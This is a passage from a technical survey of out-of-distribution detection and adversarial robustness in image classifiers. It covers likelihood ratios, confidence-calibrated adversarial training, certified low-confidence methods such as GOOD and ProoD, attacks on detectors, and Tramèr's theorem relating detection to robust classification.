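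The model may also be misspecified, meaning that it can't represent the true distribution. If half of the data lie near −1 and half near 1, for instance, the best-fitting single bell curve peaks at 0, where there are no data. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) argues that image models are probably misspecified. *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) replies that likelihood can fail as an outlier score without misspecification, since a more general version of the typical-set test worked well in the same experiments. The perfect-model example confirms that misspecification isn't necessary for the paradox. It is harder to tell whether it contributes for real photographs, because nobody knows their true density.

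### Why the comparison needs a second distribution

Suppose that foreign inputs follow a known distribution p_out and familiar ones follow p_in. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, states that the best test uses the likelihood ratio

LR(x) = p_out(x) / p_in(x)

For any chosen false positive rate, no other test has higher recall. If a share π of all inputs is foreign, the ratio also gives the probability that a particular input is:

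P(foreign | x) = 1 / [1 + (1 − π) / (π · LR(x))]

In the example with two bell curves, the training density is highest at x = 0, but the foreign density there is ten times higher. An input at x = 0 therefore has a 91% probability of being foreign if half of all inputs are foreign, and a 9% probability if only 1% are. The training density alone isn't enough to calculate either probability.

The ratio also doesn't depend on how the data are encoded. Storing the square of each brightness value instead of the value itself can change which of two images has the higher density. But for any given image, it multiplies p_in and p_out by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same.

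Li and colleagues give another example where a better density model is a worse detector. Familiar data have mean 0, foreign data have mean 2, and both have standard deviation 1. The correct density model flags points far from 0 on either side, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centered far to the left, flags the points furthest to the right and gets 0.92. The wrong model does better because the foreign data happen to be on the right, a fact the designer can't learn from the familiar data.

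Designers rarely have p_out. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) built a substitute from the training data. The researchers had found that likelihood depended heavily on background. In a model of clothing pictures, it correlated at 0.85 with the share of black pixels, and in a model of bacterial DNA, it depended on how many of the letters were G or C. So they trained a second model on copies of the data with some values randomly replaced, typically 10% to 20%, which damages the shapes but preserves the background statistics. Dividing the first model's likelihood by the second's should then roughly cancel the effect of the background.

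| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | AUROC, likelihood | AUROC, likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.089 | 0.994 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.095 | 0.930 |
| DNA of bacteria known before 2011 | DNA of bacteria discovered after 2016 | 0.626 | 0.755 |

The gain was smallest on the bacteria, which are the most realistic test because new species do turn up in medical samples. Ren and colleagues also chose their settings using other unfamiliar data, such as bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016, though they found that artificial examples could be used instead.

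Zhang and Wischik argue that many apparently different remedies are likelihood ratios with different substitutes for p_out. One remedy uses a model of general photographs. Another uses the compressed size of the image, which corrects for the high likelihood of simple images. Plain likelihood is the special case in which p_out is the same everywhere.

There is a strong theoretical argument for naming dangers in advance. Once a designer names the alternative, a best test exists, but without a named alternative there is generally no test that is best against everything. The alternative can be very broad, though. Randomly altered pictures of clothing look nothing like handwritten digits, yet using them as the alternative still helped detect the digits. According to Zhang and Wischik, it is an open question how well a single substitute can stand in for many kinds of foreign data.

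New remedies were still appearing in 2026. *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes earlier ones for reducing a model's output to one or a few numbers. Its method keeps the likelihoods from inside the model, but it judges whole batches of inputs, so it wouldn't help a car decide about a single image.

### Drift toward a constant prediction

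The evidence so far might suggest that classifiers are usually overconfident about anything strange. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, a different team from the one that built ImageNet-UA, found a tendency in the other direction. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often approach the answer that a network would give if it had to ignore the input. They call this answer the optimal constant solution:

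f* = the constant f that minimizes the average of L(f, y) over the training examples

For an ordinary classifier, the constant answer is the share of each class in the training data. If 70% of the training photographs show cats, the constant answer gives "cat" a probability of 70%. If there are ten equally common classes, it gives each class 10%.

The researchers tested this on eight datasets of images and text, with three kinds of loss. To measure how unusual a set of inputs was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it from the training data. The more easily the classifier could tell them apart, the closer the network's predictions generally came to the constant.

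The likely cause is that unfamiliar inputs produce weaker signals. A layer's weights respond mainly to the few directions in feature space that mattered in training. Features of unfamiliar inputs point partly in other directions, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer, and the constants that each layer adds increasingly determine the output. In the networks studied, those constants alone produced something close to the optimal constant solution.

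Suppose the constants alone give "cat" a lead of 0.85 in the logits, which corresponds to a confidence of 0.70. A clear photograph of a cat adds 5 to the lead and raises the confidence to 0.997. If heavy blur cuts the image's contribution to 0.5, the confidence falls to 0.79, and if the image contributes nothing, it falls to 0.70.

Kang and colleagues used this drift to make a system abstain without a detector. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 to predict the reward for each possible action, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A guess that ignores the image is right one time in ten, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, whichever class it names. Abstaining always earns 0. When a strange image pushes the predictions toward these values, abstaining has the highest predicted reward.

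On four datasets, the network abstained more as the images became less like its training data, and it earned more reward than an ordinary classifier, which almost never abstained. Nobody had specified the changes in advance, so this is good evidence that a system can respond cautiously to dangers its designer never listed. However, the experiments changed how familiar classes looked and didn't introduce new ones, so they don't show whether the network would abstain on dogs that resemble cats.

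### When confidence rises and when it falls

The drift and the ReLU theorem are compatible because they describe different ways of leaving the training data. Within one linear region, the lead of class k over class j is

(v_k − v_j) · x + (a_k − a_j)

where v_k and v_j are the classes' weights. The first term is the evidence from the input and the second is constant. Multiplying x by ten keeps its direction and makes the evidence ten times larger, so confidence rises. Blur or a change of style usually turns the features away from the directions that the weights respond to. The evidence shrinks, and the prediction drifts toward the constant.

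Since a camera limits the brightness of its pixels, natural changes to images should more often cause the drift toward the constant answer, though the drift is often incomplete. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Hein and colleagues trained had an average confidence of 0.95 on its own test images, 0.80 on house numbers and 0.76 on the other classes in CIFAR-100. A complete drift would have lowered the last two figures to 0.10. The theorem is more relevant to raw measurements without a natural maximum, such as the size of a bank transfer, unless the designer limits or rescales them first.

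A classifier's confidence on an unfamiliar input depends on whether the input activates the features the network uses, not only on how different it is from the training data. A dog activates most of the features for "cat", so a network trained without dogs can still classify one confidently. Noise can also activate these features by accident. Kang and colleagues found that adding scattered bright and dark pixels to faces moved an age-estimating network further from its constant prediction and made it guess higher ages. They suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Blurring the same faces moved its predictions closer to the constant, as expected.

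An attacker can activate these features deliberately. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits to fool a classifier, the altered digits were easy to tell from the originals, but their features were larger and the predictions moved away from the constant. A network may therefore become more confident on images altered by an attacker, even if it becomes less confident on foggy ones.

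## Training a model to lose confidence, and attacking that confidence

Since an attacker can raise a network's confidence, a designer may want to train the network to lose confidence when someone tampers with an image. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2020), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, proposed a small change to adversarial training that does this. Ordinary adversarial training teaches the network to be nearly certain of the right class everywhere within the limit ε. Their method, CCAT, teaches it to be certain only on the original image and less certain as the image changes, until at the limit it gives every class equal probability. The system then abstains whenever confidence is low. This training is meant to keep the network uncertain beyond the limit and under attacks it never trained on.

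### How the training works

CCAT changes both the attack used in training and the answer that the network should give to an attacked image.

The usual attack lowers the probability a model assigns to the right class as far as possible. But if the system can abstain, the attacker needs to make it confident in a wrong answer. Here are two hypothetical alterations of a cat photograph, for a system that abstains when its confidence is below 0.6.

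| Alteration | Cat | Dog | Rabbit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.49 | 0.47 | The system abstains |
| B | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.01 | The system answers "dog" |

The usual attack would prefer A because "cat" has a lower probability there. CCAT's attack prefers B, because it solves

maximize, over changes δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, the largest p_k(x + δ) for any class k other than the right class y

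The network then trains on the altered image with a target that mixes the true label with a uniform distribution. For K classes,

target = w × (probability 1 for the right class) + (1 − w) × (probability 1/K for every class)

w = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖∞ / ε))^ρ

The constant ρ determines how quickly the weight on the true label falls, and Stutz and colleagues set it to 10. With ten classes, this value gives the following targets.

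| Size of the change | w | Target for the right class | Target for each other class |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.05 ε | 0.599 | 0.639 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 ε | 0.349 | 0.414 | 0.065 |
| 0.2 ε | 0.107 | 0.197 | 0.089 |
| 0.5 ε | 0.001 | 0.101 | 0.100 |
| ε or more | 0 | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The target is already almost uniform at half of ε. Half of each training batch consists of unaltered images with their ordinary labels, so the network is still trained to classify.

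Like the ordinary min-max objective, this one puts no constraint on images beyond ε, but it changes the behavior that the network has to extrapolate. Certainty in "cat" has to end somewhere, since there are dogs further out, and ordinary training doesn't specify where. A prediction that gives every class equal probability makes sense almost anywhere, so the network can extend it outward unchanged. This is a plausible guess about how networks extrapolate, but the objective doesn't enforce it.

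The fading target should also reduce the loss of ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues prove this for a toy problem with two points exactly ε apart, one with 30% of the data and the other with 70%, and with different labels. Each point is a permitted alteration of the other, so adversarial training uses both labels as targets at both points. Its lowest possible error is 30%, which it reaches by predicting the more common label everywhere. CCAT uses a uniform target when a point appears as an alteration of the other, and the point's own label otherwise. The correct label therefore still gets the higher probability at each point, and the error is zero. On CIFAR-10, without abstaining, CCAT misclassified 10.1% of unaltered images, compared with 16.6% for adversarial training on a similar half-and-half mixture and 8.3% for an undefended network.

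### The original tests

Stutz and colleagues chose the confidence threshold so that the system accepted 99% of the unaltered images it classified correctly. They then attacked 1,000 test images with seven kinds of attack, with up to 50 random restarts and 5,000 steps, and kept the worst result for each image. Their measure of error allows for abstention:

robust error = (images with an altered version that the system accepts and misclassifies) / (images with any version that the system accepts)

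If attackers get a wrong answer accepted for 30 of 100 images, and 80 of the 100 have some version that passes the threshold, the robust error is 30/80, or 37.5%.

The table compares CCAT with half-and-half adversarial training. Both networks trained only against L∞ changes of up to 0.03 on a color scale from 0 to 1, and both could abstain. SVHN, the collection of house-number photographs, is the familiar data here.

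| Attack | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞, 0.03 (used in training) | 56.0% | 39.1% | 62.7% | 68.4% |
| L∞, 0.06 | 88.4% | 53.1% | 93.7% | 92.4% |
| L2, 2 | 99.4% | 29.0% | 98.4% | 52.2% |
| L1, 24 | 99.5% | 31.7% | 98.4% | 58.8% |
| L0, 10 pixels | 73.6% | 3.5% | 74.4% | 23.0% |
| Any change to a three-pixel border | 33.6% | 3.7% | 78.7% | 66.1% |

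The improvement is very large under L2 and L1 attacks, neither of which had to be specified during training. In another test, the attack started from random noise and modified it to raise the network's confidence. CCAT accepted none of the resulting images, while the adversarially trained networks accepted at least 75%.

CCAT also had a lower error under L2 attacks, 52.2% against 88.5%, than a CIFAR-10 network that had trained on L∞, L2 and L1 changes together. That comparison is less controlled, because the two networks had different designs and the test attacks were much larger than the L2 changes the other network had trained on.

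The method failed against larger L∞ changes on CIFAR-10. Its error was 92.4%, compared with 90.3% for a network trained only on attacked images and 81.0% for a larger network trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. So even in the original tests, the model's uncertainty didn't always extend to a larger version of the attack used in training.

Under L∞ attacks on SVHN, the best single run against CCAT achieved an error of 23.6%, while all the runs together achieved 39.1%. For ordinary adversarial training, the figures were 52.1% and 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues take CCAT's larger gap as evidence that it is harder to break. But if each run finds failures that the others miss, there may well be more that none of them found.

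### Stronger attacks and the price of abstaining

Chen, Raghuram and colleagues (2023) built stronger attacks in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* and found many more failures. Under L∞ changes about twice as large as those in training, the new attacks cut CCAT's accuracy on SVHN from 62.3% to 9.1%, counting abstention on an altered image as a success. In their main comparison, which combined several attacks, CCAT's error was 94.5% on SVHN and 91.2% on CIFAR-10. Ordinary adversarial training with the same option to abstain had slightly lower error, at 88.2% and 89.5%.

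Part of the original claim still held. On handwritten digits, with changes of up to 0.3 in training and 0.4 in testing, CCAT had an error of 24.5%, while ordinary adversarial training failed on every image. Chen and colleagues didn't retest the L2, L1 and L0 attacks, so their work doesn't refute the 29.0% error under L2 attacks on SVHN. But that error was measured with the same kind of attack that proved too weak under L∞ limits.

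*Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart* (2021) had already raised a more basic doubt. CCAT's training sets a target for the model's confidence in the true class, but a deployed system doesn't know the true class, so it uses the confidence of its top answer. These differ on a misclassified image, and the confidence in the top answer may not be calibrated even if the confidence in the true class is.

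Chen and colleagues also object to treating abstention as free. For 99.3% of the digits, they found an altered version within 0.02 of the original, a twentieth of the test limit, on which CCAT abstained. An attacker who only wants to disrupt a service could exploit this. If a car abstains on a slightly altered speed-limit sign, for example, a person may have to take over. Chen and colleagues therefore charge for abstaining on an image changed by r, with a cost such as

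cost(r) = (1 − r/ε)^t

With t = 2, the penalty for abstaining is 0.56 if the change is a quarter of the limit and 0.06 if it is three quarters. The penalty is larger for small changes because they should leave the image easy to classify.

Their own defense starts with an adversarially trained network and abstains if a further small change to the input would alter the answer. On the digits, it reduced the error to 9.6% under changes of up to 0.4. If a network is right within 0.3 of the original, and the system accepts an answer only when it stays the same within another 0.1, a wrong answer shouldn't be accepted until the change exceeds 0.4. The protection therefore extends beyond the training limit, but by a distance the designer chose. On CIFAR-10, the error under the larger changes was still 78.1% at best.

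### Certified low confidence

Tests like these can't rule out a better attack, but a proof can. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained networks with a provable upper limit on their confidence around a given unfamiliar image. Their method, GOOD, uses interval bounds, which track the range of values that each number in the network could take:

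1. Replace each pixel value with the interval from ε below it to ε above it.
2. For each weighted sum in the next layer, find the largest possible value by using the top of the interval where the weight is positive and the bottom where it is negative. Do the reverse for the smallest.
3. Apply ReLU to both ends of the resulting interval.
4. Repeat until the last layer, and compute the largest possible lead of each class over every other class.

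Suppose two pixels have values of 0.5 and 0.3, and ε is 0.1. Their intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 and 0.2 to 0.4. If the next layer computes 2 × (first pixel) − 3 × (second pixel) + 0.5, the original pixels give 0.6. The largest possible result is 1.2 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, and the smallest is 0.8 − 1.2 + 0.5 = 0.1.

If u_kl is the largest possible lead of class k over class l, then for every permitted change

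confidence in class k ≤ 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl), where u_kk = 0

With ten classes, if no class can lead any other by more than 1, confidence can't exceed 23%.

The bounds are always valid but can be loose, because they ignore how values depend on each other. If two units always produce the same number, somewhere between 0.1 and 1.1, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic only establishes that it lies between −1 and 1. The looseness accumulates across layers, so GOOD trains the network to keep the bounds small. Its outliers came from a collection of 50 million web photographs.

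One example is a photograph of a chimpanzee, shown to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, which has no chimpanzee class. An ordinary network called it a dog with 100% confidence. Outlier exposure reduced the confidence to 15%, but a barely visible change to the image, at most 0.01 per color value, raised it back to 100%. A GOOD network's confidence is proven to stay at or below 22.7% under any change of that size.

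The guarantee covers only changes to this particular photograph, so the network may still be confident about other unfamiliar objects. GOOD's bounds were often low on kinds of images it wasn't trained on, but that is an experimental result, like the generalization of outlier exposure.

The bounds are much more useful on some tasks than on others. Bitterwolf and colleagues measured a guaranteed AUROC, which assumes that every unfamiliar image gets the highest confidence its bound allows. With house numbers as the familiar data, it was at least 0.97 on all four sets of unfamiliar images in the main comparison. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar data, requiring low bounds for all the training outliers gave a guaranteed AUROC of 0.54, but AUROC on unaltered images fell to 0.70, compared with 0.84 for the ordinary network. Many of the outliers showed familiar classes,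 so the network could meet the requirement only by losing confidence in familiar images too. Applying the requirement to only the easiest 80% of outliers raised AUROC on unaltered images to 0.86 but lowered the guaranteed AUROC to 0.42.

The GOOD network was almost as accurate as an undefended network of the same design. It classified 96.3% of house numbers correctly, while an earlier network trained with interval bounds to certify its answers on familiar images managed 85.2%. Certifying uncertainty about strange images seems to reduce accuracy much less than certifying correct answers on familiar ones. But interval bounds work best in fairly shallow networks, so GOOD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 90% when deeper networks reached 95%.

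### Separating the guarantee from the classifier

Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided most of this cost by using two networks. A small one, trained with interval bounds, estimates the probability q(x) that an image is familiar. An ordinary classifier of any design estimates the class probabilities c_k(x) on the assumption that it is. The combined system, ProoD, gives class k the probability

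p_k(x) = q(x) · c_k(x) + (1 − q(x)) / K

Since c_k(x) can't exceed 1, a bound on q also bounds the confidence of the whole system. With ten classes, if no permitted change can raise q above 0.2, confidence can't exceed 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 0.28, even if an attacker makes the classifier completely certain.

ProoD also solves the problem in the ReLU theorem, where confidence rises toward 1 as an input grows. The small network's last layer has only negative weights, and ReLU makes the values entering that layer nonnegative. As the input grows, these values grow too and push q toward zero, so confidence approaches 1/K. The proof requires at least one of these values to keep growing, which was true in every case Meinke and colleagues checked.

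The table gives their results for telling CIFAR-10 images from CIFAR-100 images. The attack may change each color value by up to 0.01, and it applies only to the unfamiliar images.

| Method | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | AUROC, unaltered | AUROC, strongest attacks tried | AUROC, guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Outlier exposure | 94.9% | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0 |
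| GOOD, easiest 80% of outliers | 87.4% | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| ProoD | 95.0% | 0.90 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

The guarantee therefore barely reduces accuracy, and the small gap between the last two columns for ProoD means that better attacks could lower its AUROC only slightly further. But the guaranteed AUROC of 0.46 is slightly worse than guessing. On larger photographs of animals it was better, between 0.53 and 0.67 for four kinds of unfamiliar image.

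A guaranteed AUROC doesn't give a designer a usable threshold. Meinke and colleagues report that no current method, including theirs, provides a useful proven limit on how many attacked unfamiliar images pass at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. The guarantee also covers only L∞ changes, requires a suitable collection of outliers, and doesn't protect familiar images from attack.

### Attacks aimed at the detector

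Detectors without certificates have done poorly in later tests. Meinke and colleagues found two published defenses much less robust than their evaluations had suggested. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, tested a wider range and blamed the earlier optimism on weak evaluations. Some researchers had allowed only tiny changes, such as 1/255 per color value. Others had attacked the classifier and then checked whether the detector still worked.

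The second mistake, attacking the classifier instead of the detector's score, can make a detector look much more robust than it is. OSAD is a defense that combines adversarial training with layers meant to remove noise. Its detector had an AUROC of 0.81 when the attack targeted the classifier, but 0.54 when it targeted the detector's own score.

The table shows some of their results with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, changes of up to 8/255, and attacks on the detector itself. OpenMax is a score computed from recalibrated logits.

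| Detector | No attack | Familiar images attacked | Unfamiliar images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transformer, Mahalanobis | 0.995 | 0.14 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Adversarially trained classifier, OpenMax | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| OSAD, OpenMax | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| Adversarial training with attacked outliers, confidence | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.29 |
| ATD, the new defense | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

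When attackers altered both ordinary and strange inputs, every earlier detector in the comparison did worse than guessing. This test, shown in the last column, is harsh because it effectively doubles the attacker's allowance. A fraudster who wants a strange transaction accepted, for example, has little reason to make ordinary ones look strange as well. When attackers altered only one kind of input, several defended detectors stayed slightly above 0.5.

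A designer could respond to an AUROC near zero by reversing the detector's decisions, but that would work only until the attackers noticed and reversed their attack too.

ATD does better because it trains against attacks on the detector. It learns to separate familiar images from photographs of food and from artificial examples made by a second network, while an attack alters the familiar images and the food photographs. The unfamiliar test images included birds, flowers and handwritten digits, so the detector didn't need to train on the kinds of images it would face. But the attacks in training and testing had the same L∞ limit, so these results don't show that it can withstand a different kind of change.

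### Sixteen detectors and two kinds of attack

An attacker may not know that a detector exists, which makes the detector's task easier. In *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for Post-hoc OOD Detectors*, Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) tested this case for 16 detectors that work with an already trained network. They attacked only the classifier, then measured how well each detector told the attacked images from ordinary ones. The PGD attack raises the classifier's loss as far as it can within a limit on how much the image may change, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the classifier's answer. Here are some of the AUROCs for an ImageNet classifier.

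| Detector | PGD | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.04 | 0.61 |
| Energy | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| Nearest neighbors | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Mahalanobis | 1.00 | 0.49 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, which subtracts the distance from the training data as a whole | 0.95 | 0.65 |

The PGD images almost always scored as more familiar than real photographs on both confidence and energy. This fits the earlier finding that attacks can enlarge the features a network relies on. The two scores worked better against DeepFool because it stops soon after the network's answer changes, where confidence tends to be lower.

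The Mahalanobis detector had the opposite problem, catching practically every PGD image but doing no better than guessing against DeepFool. A designer who tested it only against PGD would think it far more reliable than it is. Lorenz and colleagues judge all 16 detectors inadequate and recommend a series of harder tests, ending with attacks designed to defeat the specific detector.

### Defending against both directions

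An attacker can raise the score of an unfamiliar image so the detector accepts it, or lower the score of a familiar image so the detector flags it. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) found that protection against one of these attacks may not help against the other. PRO, a 2025 detector, alters each input to reduce the network's confidence and uses the reduced confidence as its score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and changes of up to 8/255, one version of PRO had an AUROC of 0.54 against attacks that lower the score but only 0.20 against attacks that raise it.

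Their own detector, ROSS, makes 25 noisy copies of each image and scores each one. It takes the median score and adds a bonus if the median is high and the scores vary little, since familiar images tend to have more stable scores. The best version achieved about 0.59 in both directions on CIFAR-10, while plain confidence had 0.28 and 0.04. On CIFAR-100, every version stayed below 0.5. Even the CIFAR-10 result may be too favorable, because the attacks in the main comparison used the gradients of the underlying score rather than those of the complete detector.

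Newer models that answer questions about images have a similar problem. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers a simple guarantee for their confidence scores. If no attack can shift a score by more than γ, a right answer that starts more than 2γ above a wrong one will stay above it. With γ = 0.1, scores of 0.9 and 0.6 can't change places. None of the confidence scores in the study met this guarantee. A score that doesn't meet it can still be useful on average, but the designer has no guarantee for the worst case.

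### A threat model for the detector

These failures are a good reason to extend Carlini and colleagues' demand for a threat model to any detector that may face an attacker.

The attacker's goal matters because a detector can fail by accepting too much or by flagging too much. Researchers disagree about which response is the error when an image of a cat has been altered so that the classifier labels it a dog. Lorenz and colleagues want the detector to flag the image. *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (2025) criticizes earlier studies for treating such images as out-of-distribution, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues also want the detector to accept them as in-distribution. Meinke and colleagues think it depends on the change, since some alterations look like ordinary camera noise and others are highly unusual.

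The attacker's knowledge accounts for the gap between OSAD's two results. Any guarantee that a detector will flag an unfamiliar image must limit the attacker's capabilities. An attacker who can change every pixel freely can turn a photograph of an airplane into one of a cat, and the detector would then be right to accept it.

Supporters of OOD detection can accept all this and still claim that their approach is fairly general. A limit of 0.01 per color value doesn't depend on what an image shows, so the designer of a GOOD network doesn't have to think of chimpanzees. The designer only has to specify how far an attacker can alter an input, which is much shorter than a list of everything that might appear. This reply is strong where such a limit is realistic, but weaker for the video pirate or the fraudster, who can make large changes of many kinds.

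The attack results also have little bearing on dangers that involve no attacker, such as fog or a new hospital scanner, because nobody is searching for the pixel changes that would make the network confident. Ordinary benchmarks are more relevant there, despite their own problems. A bank can't rely on those benchmarks in the same way, because a fraudster who sees which transactions pass can keep adjusting the next one.

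## What has been proved about detection and abstention

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is almost as hard as classifying them correctly, if the changes have a size limit and running time doesn't matter. This holds even though detection seems easier, since a detector only has to notice that someone has tampered with a photograph of a cat, not work out that the photograph shows a cat. Anyone with a detector that withstands changes of up to ε can build a classifier that withstands changes of up to ε/2.

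### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that can abstain. It is robust on an image x, at distance ε, if it labels x correctly and, for every other image within ε of x, either gives the right label or abstains. The theorem treats x's label as the right one for all of these images, so it assumes that no change within ε alters the true label, for example by turning a cat into a dog. An ordinary classifier can't abstain, so it is robust only if it labels every image within ε of x correctly.

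Suppose an attacker changes x by at most ε/2 and submits the result, x̂. Tramèr's classifier handles x̂ like this:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, answer with that label.
2. If it abstains, search all the images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does label, and answer with that label.

If the detector is robust on x at distance ε, the answer is always right. A label from step 1 is right because x̂ is within ε of x. In step 2, the search can't come up empty, since x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector labels x. The search may find some other image x′ instead, but the triangle inequality gives

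distance(x, x′) ≤ distance(x, x̂) + distance(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

so x′ is also close enough to x that any label the detector gives it is right.

Error-correcting codes work the same way. Suppose a sender transmits the codeword 000 for "no" and 111 for "yes". If one or two digits flip, the receiver gets a string such as 010 or 110 and can tell there was an error. The receiver can also try to correct the message by choosing the nearer codeword, but this works only if a single digit flipped. If two flips turn 000 into 110, the nearer codeword is 111. In general, a code that can detect k errors can correct up to k/2. In the theorem, unaltered images correspond to the codewords.

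The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2. The system classifies an input x̂, then searches for any image within ε/2 of x̂ that the classifier labels differently, and abstains if there is one. Suppose the system wrongly accepted the label "dog" for an image x̂ within ε of a cat photograph x. The classifier would then have to output "dog" everywhere within ε/2 of x̂, including at the point halfway between x̂ and x. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier always outputs "cat", so the mistake is impossible. The defense of Chen and colleagues approximates this construction in practice by abstaining if a further small change would alter the classifier's output.

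The reverse construction reduces accuracy on unaltered images to the classifier's accuracy under attack, because the system abstains on any unaltered image that the classifier labels correctly but not robustly.

### An audit of fourteen detectors

The theorem lets people check claims about detectors against claims about classifiers, which researchers have tested much more thoroughly. If a designer claimed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L∞ changes of up to 4/255, most experts would be suspicious, because the best classifier trained without extra data managed about 79% when Tramèr wrote. A second designer might claim 90% under changes of up to 8/255, counting abstention on an altered image as a success. Apart from running time, this claim is equivalent to the first, although it sounds more modest.

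Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the published results implied a classifier much better than any that exists. The table shows results for detectors by Lee, Miller, Raghuram, Roth, Jha and their colleagues. Lee's is the original Mahalanobis detector, and Roth's and Jha's are the two that passed the check.

| Detector | Images | Limit on changes | Claimed accuracy, with abstention | Best classifier at half the limit |
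|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller | CIFAR-10 | L2, 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram | CIFAR-10 | L2, 4.0 | 56% | 10% |
| Roth | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| Jha | ImageNet | L∞, 2/255 | 30% | 55% |

Some of the claimed accuracies are cautious estimates. Raghuram's system misclassified 5% of ordinary images, wrongly flagged 20% and missed up to 19% of attacks. If these errors never coincide, they affect 44% of images, leaving 56% handled correctly. On handwritten digits, the same detector was claimed to withstand L2 changes of up to 8.9. That is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could turn one digit into another.

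If a detector fails the check, either its designers have accidentally made a breakthrough in classification or it is less robust than they believed. The theorem doesn't establish which, but the second explanation is much more likely. Most of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, and in 2017 Carlini and David Wagner had already bypassed all ten detectors they examined. The Mahalanobis result still fails the check despite progress since the audit. It implies 81% accuracy under changes of 10/255, while the leading classifiers on RobustBench in early 2025 managed roughly 75% under smaller changes of 8/255.

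Results for defenses with mathematical certificates closely match the theorem. One certified classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% on CIFAR-10 under changes of up to 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% under changes of up to 8/255.

The theorem's main limitation is that it ignores running time. If each of the 3,072 color values in a CIFAR-10 image can change by up to 4 levels in either direction, step 2 has to search 9^3,072 images. A sceptic could say that it would be unsurprising for such an impossibly slow classifier to be very robust. Tramèr replies that lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. Adversarial training can already fit the attacked training images of CIFAR-10 perfectly, and the construction needs no more training data than the detector did. This is a reasonable argument but not a proof, and he says he doesn't know whether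 extra computation could help.

The proof also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. An attack that covers one small block of the picture has no such measure, because two small blocks in opposite corners don't add up to one slightly larger block. The theorem also doesn't apply to a photograph of an airplane or a scan from a new machine, since neither is an altered version of a familiar image. It therefore weakens the case for detection mainly where the designer has already named the danger as small changes to ordinary inputs.

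### Can a detector learn from familiar data alone?

For inputs that don't start from a familiar image, the basic difficulty is that the training data contain no examples of what the detector has to catch. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) study when learning is still possible. They consider a collection of situations, each with a familiar distribution and an unfamiliar one. The learner sees only labeled examples from the familiar distribution. They call detection learnable if, as the training set grows, some method's error approaches the lowest error achievable by any rule it can choose. The same rate of convergence must hold for every situation in the collection.

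The correct labels for familiar inputs come from the training distribution, while all unfamiliar inputs share one extra label, "out-of-distribution". Let R_in(h) be the error of a rule h on familiar inputs, R_out(h) its error on unfamiliar ones, and π the share of inputs that are unfamiliar. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable only if, for every π from 0 up to but not including 1,

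lowest [(1 − π) R_in(h) + π R_out(h)] = (1 − π) · lowest R_in(h) + π · lowest R_out(h)

The left side uses one rule for both kinds of input, while the right side allows each kind to have its own best rule. The condition is necessary because the learner can't infer anything about π from the training data. If π is close to 0, the learner needs a rule that is nearly perfect on familiar inputs, and if π is close to 1, it needs one that is nearly perfect on unfamiliar inputs. It therefore needs a single rule that is as good as possible on both.

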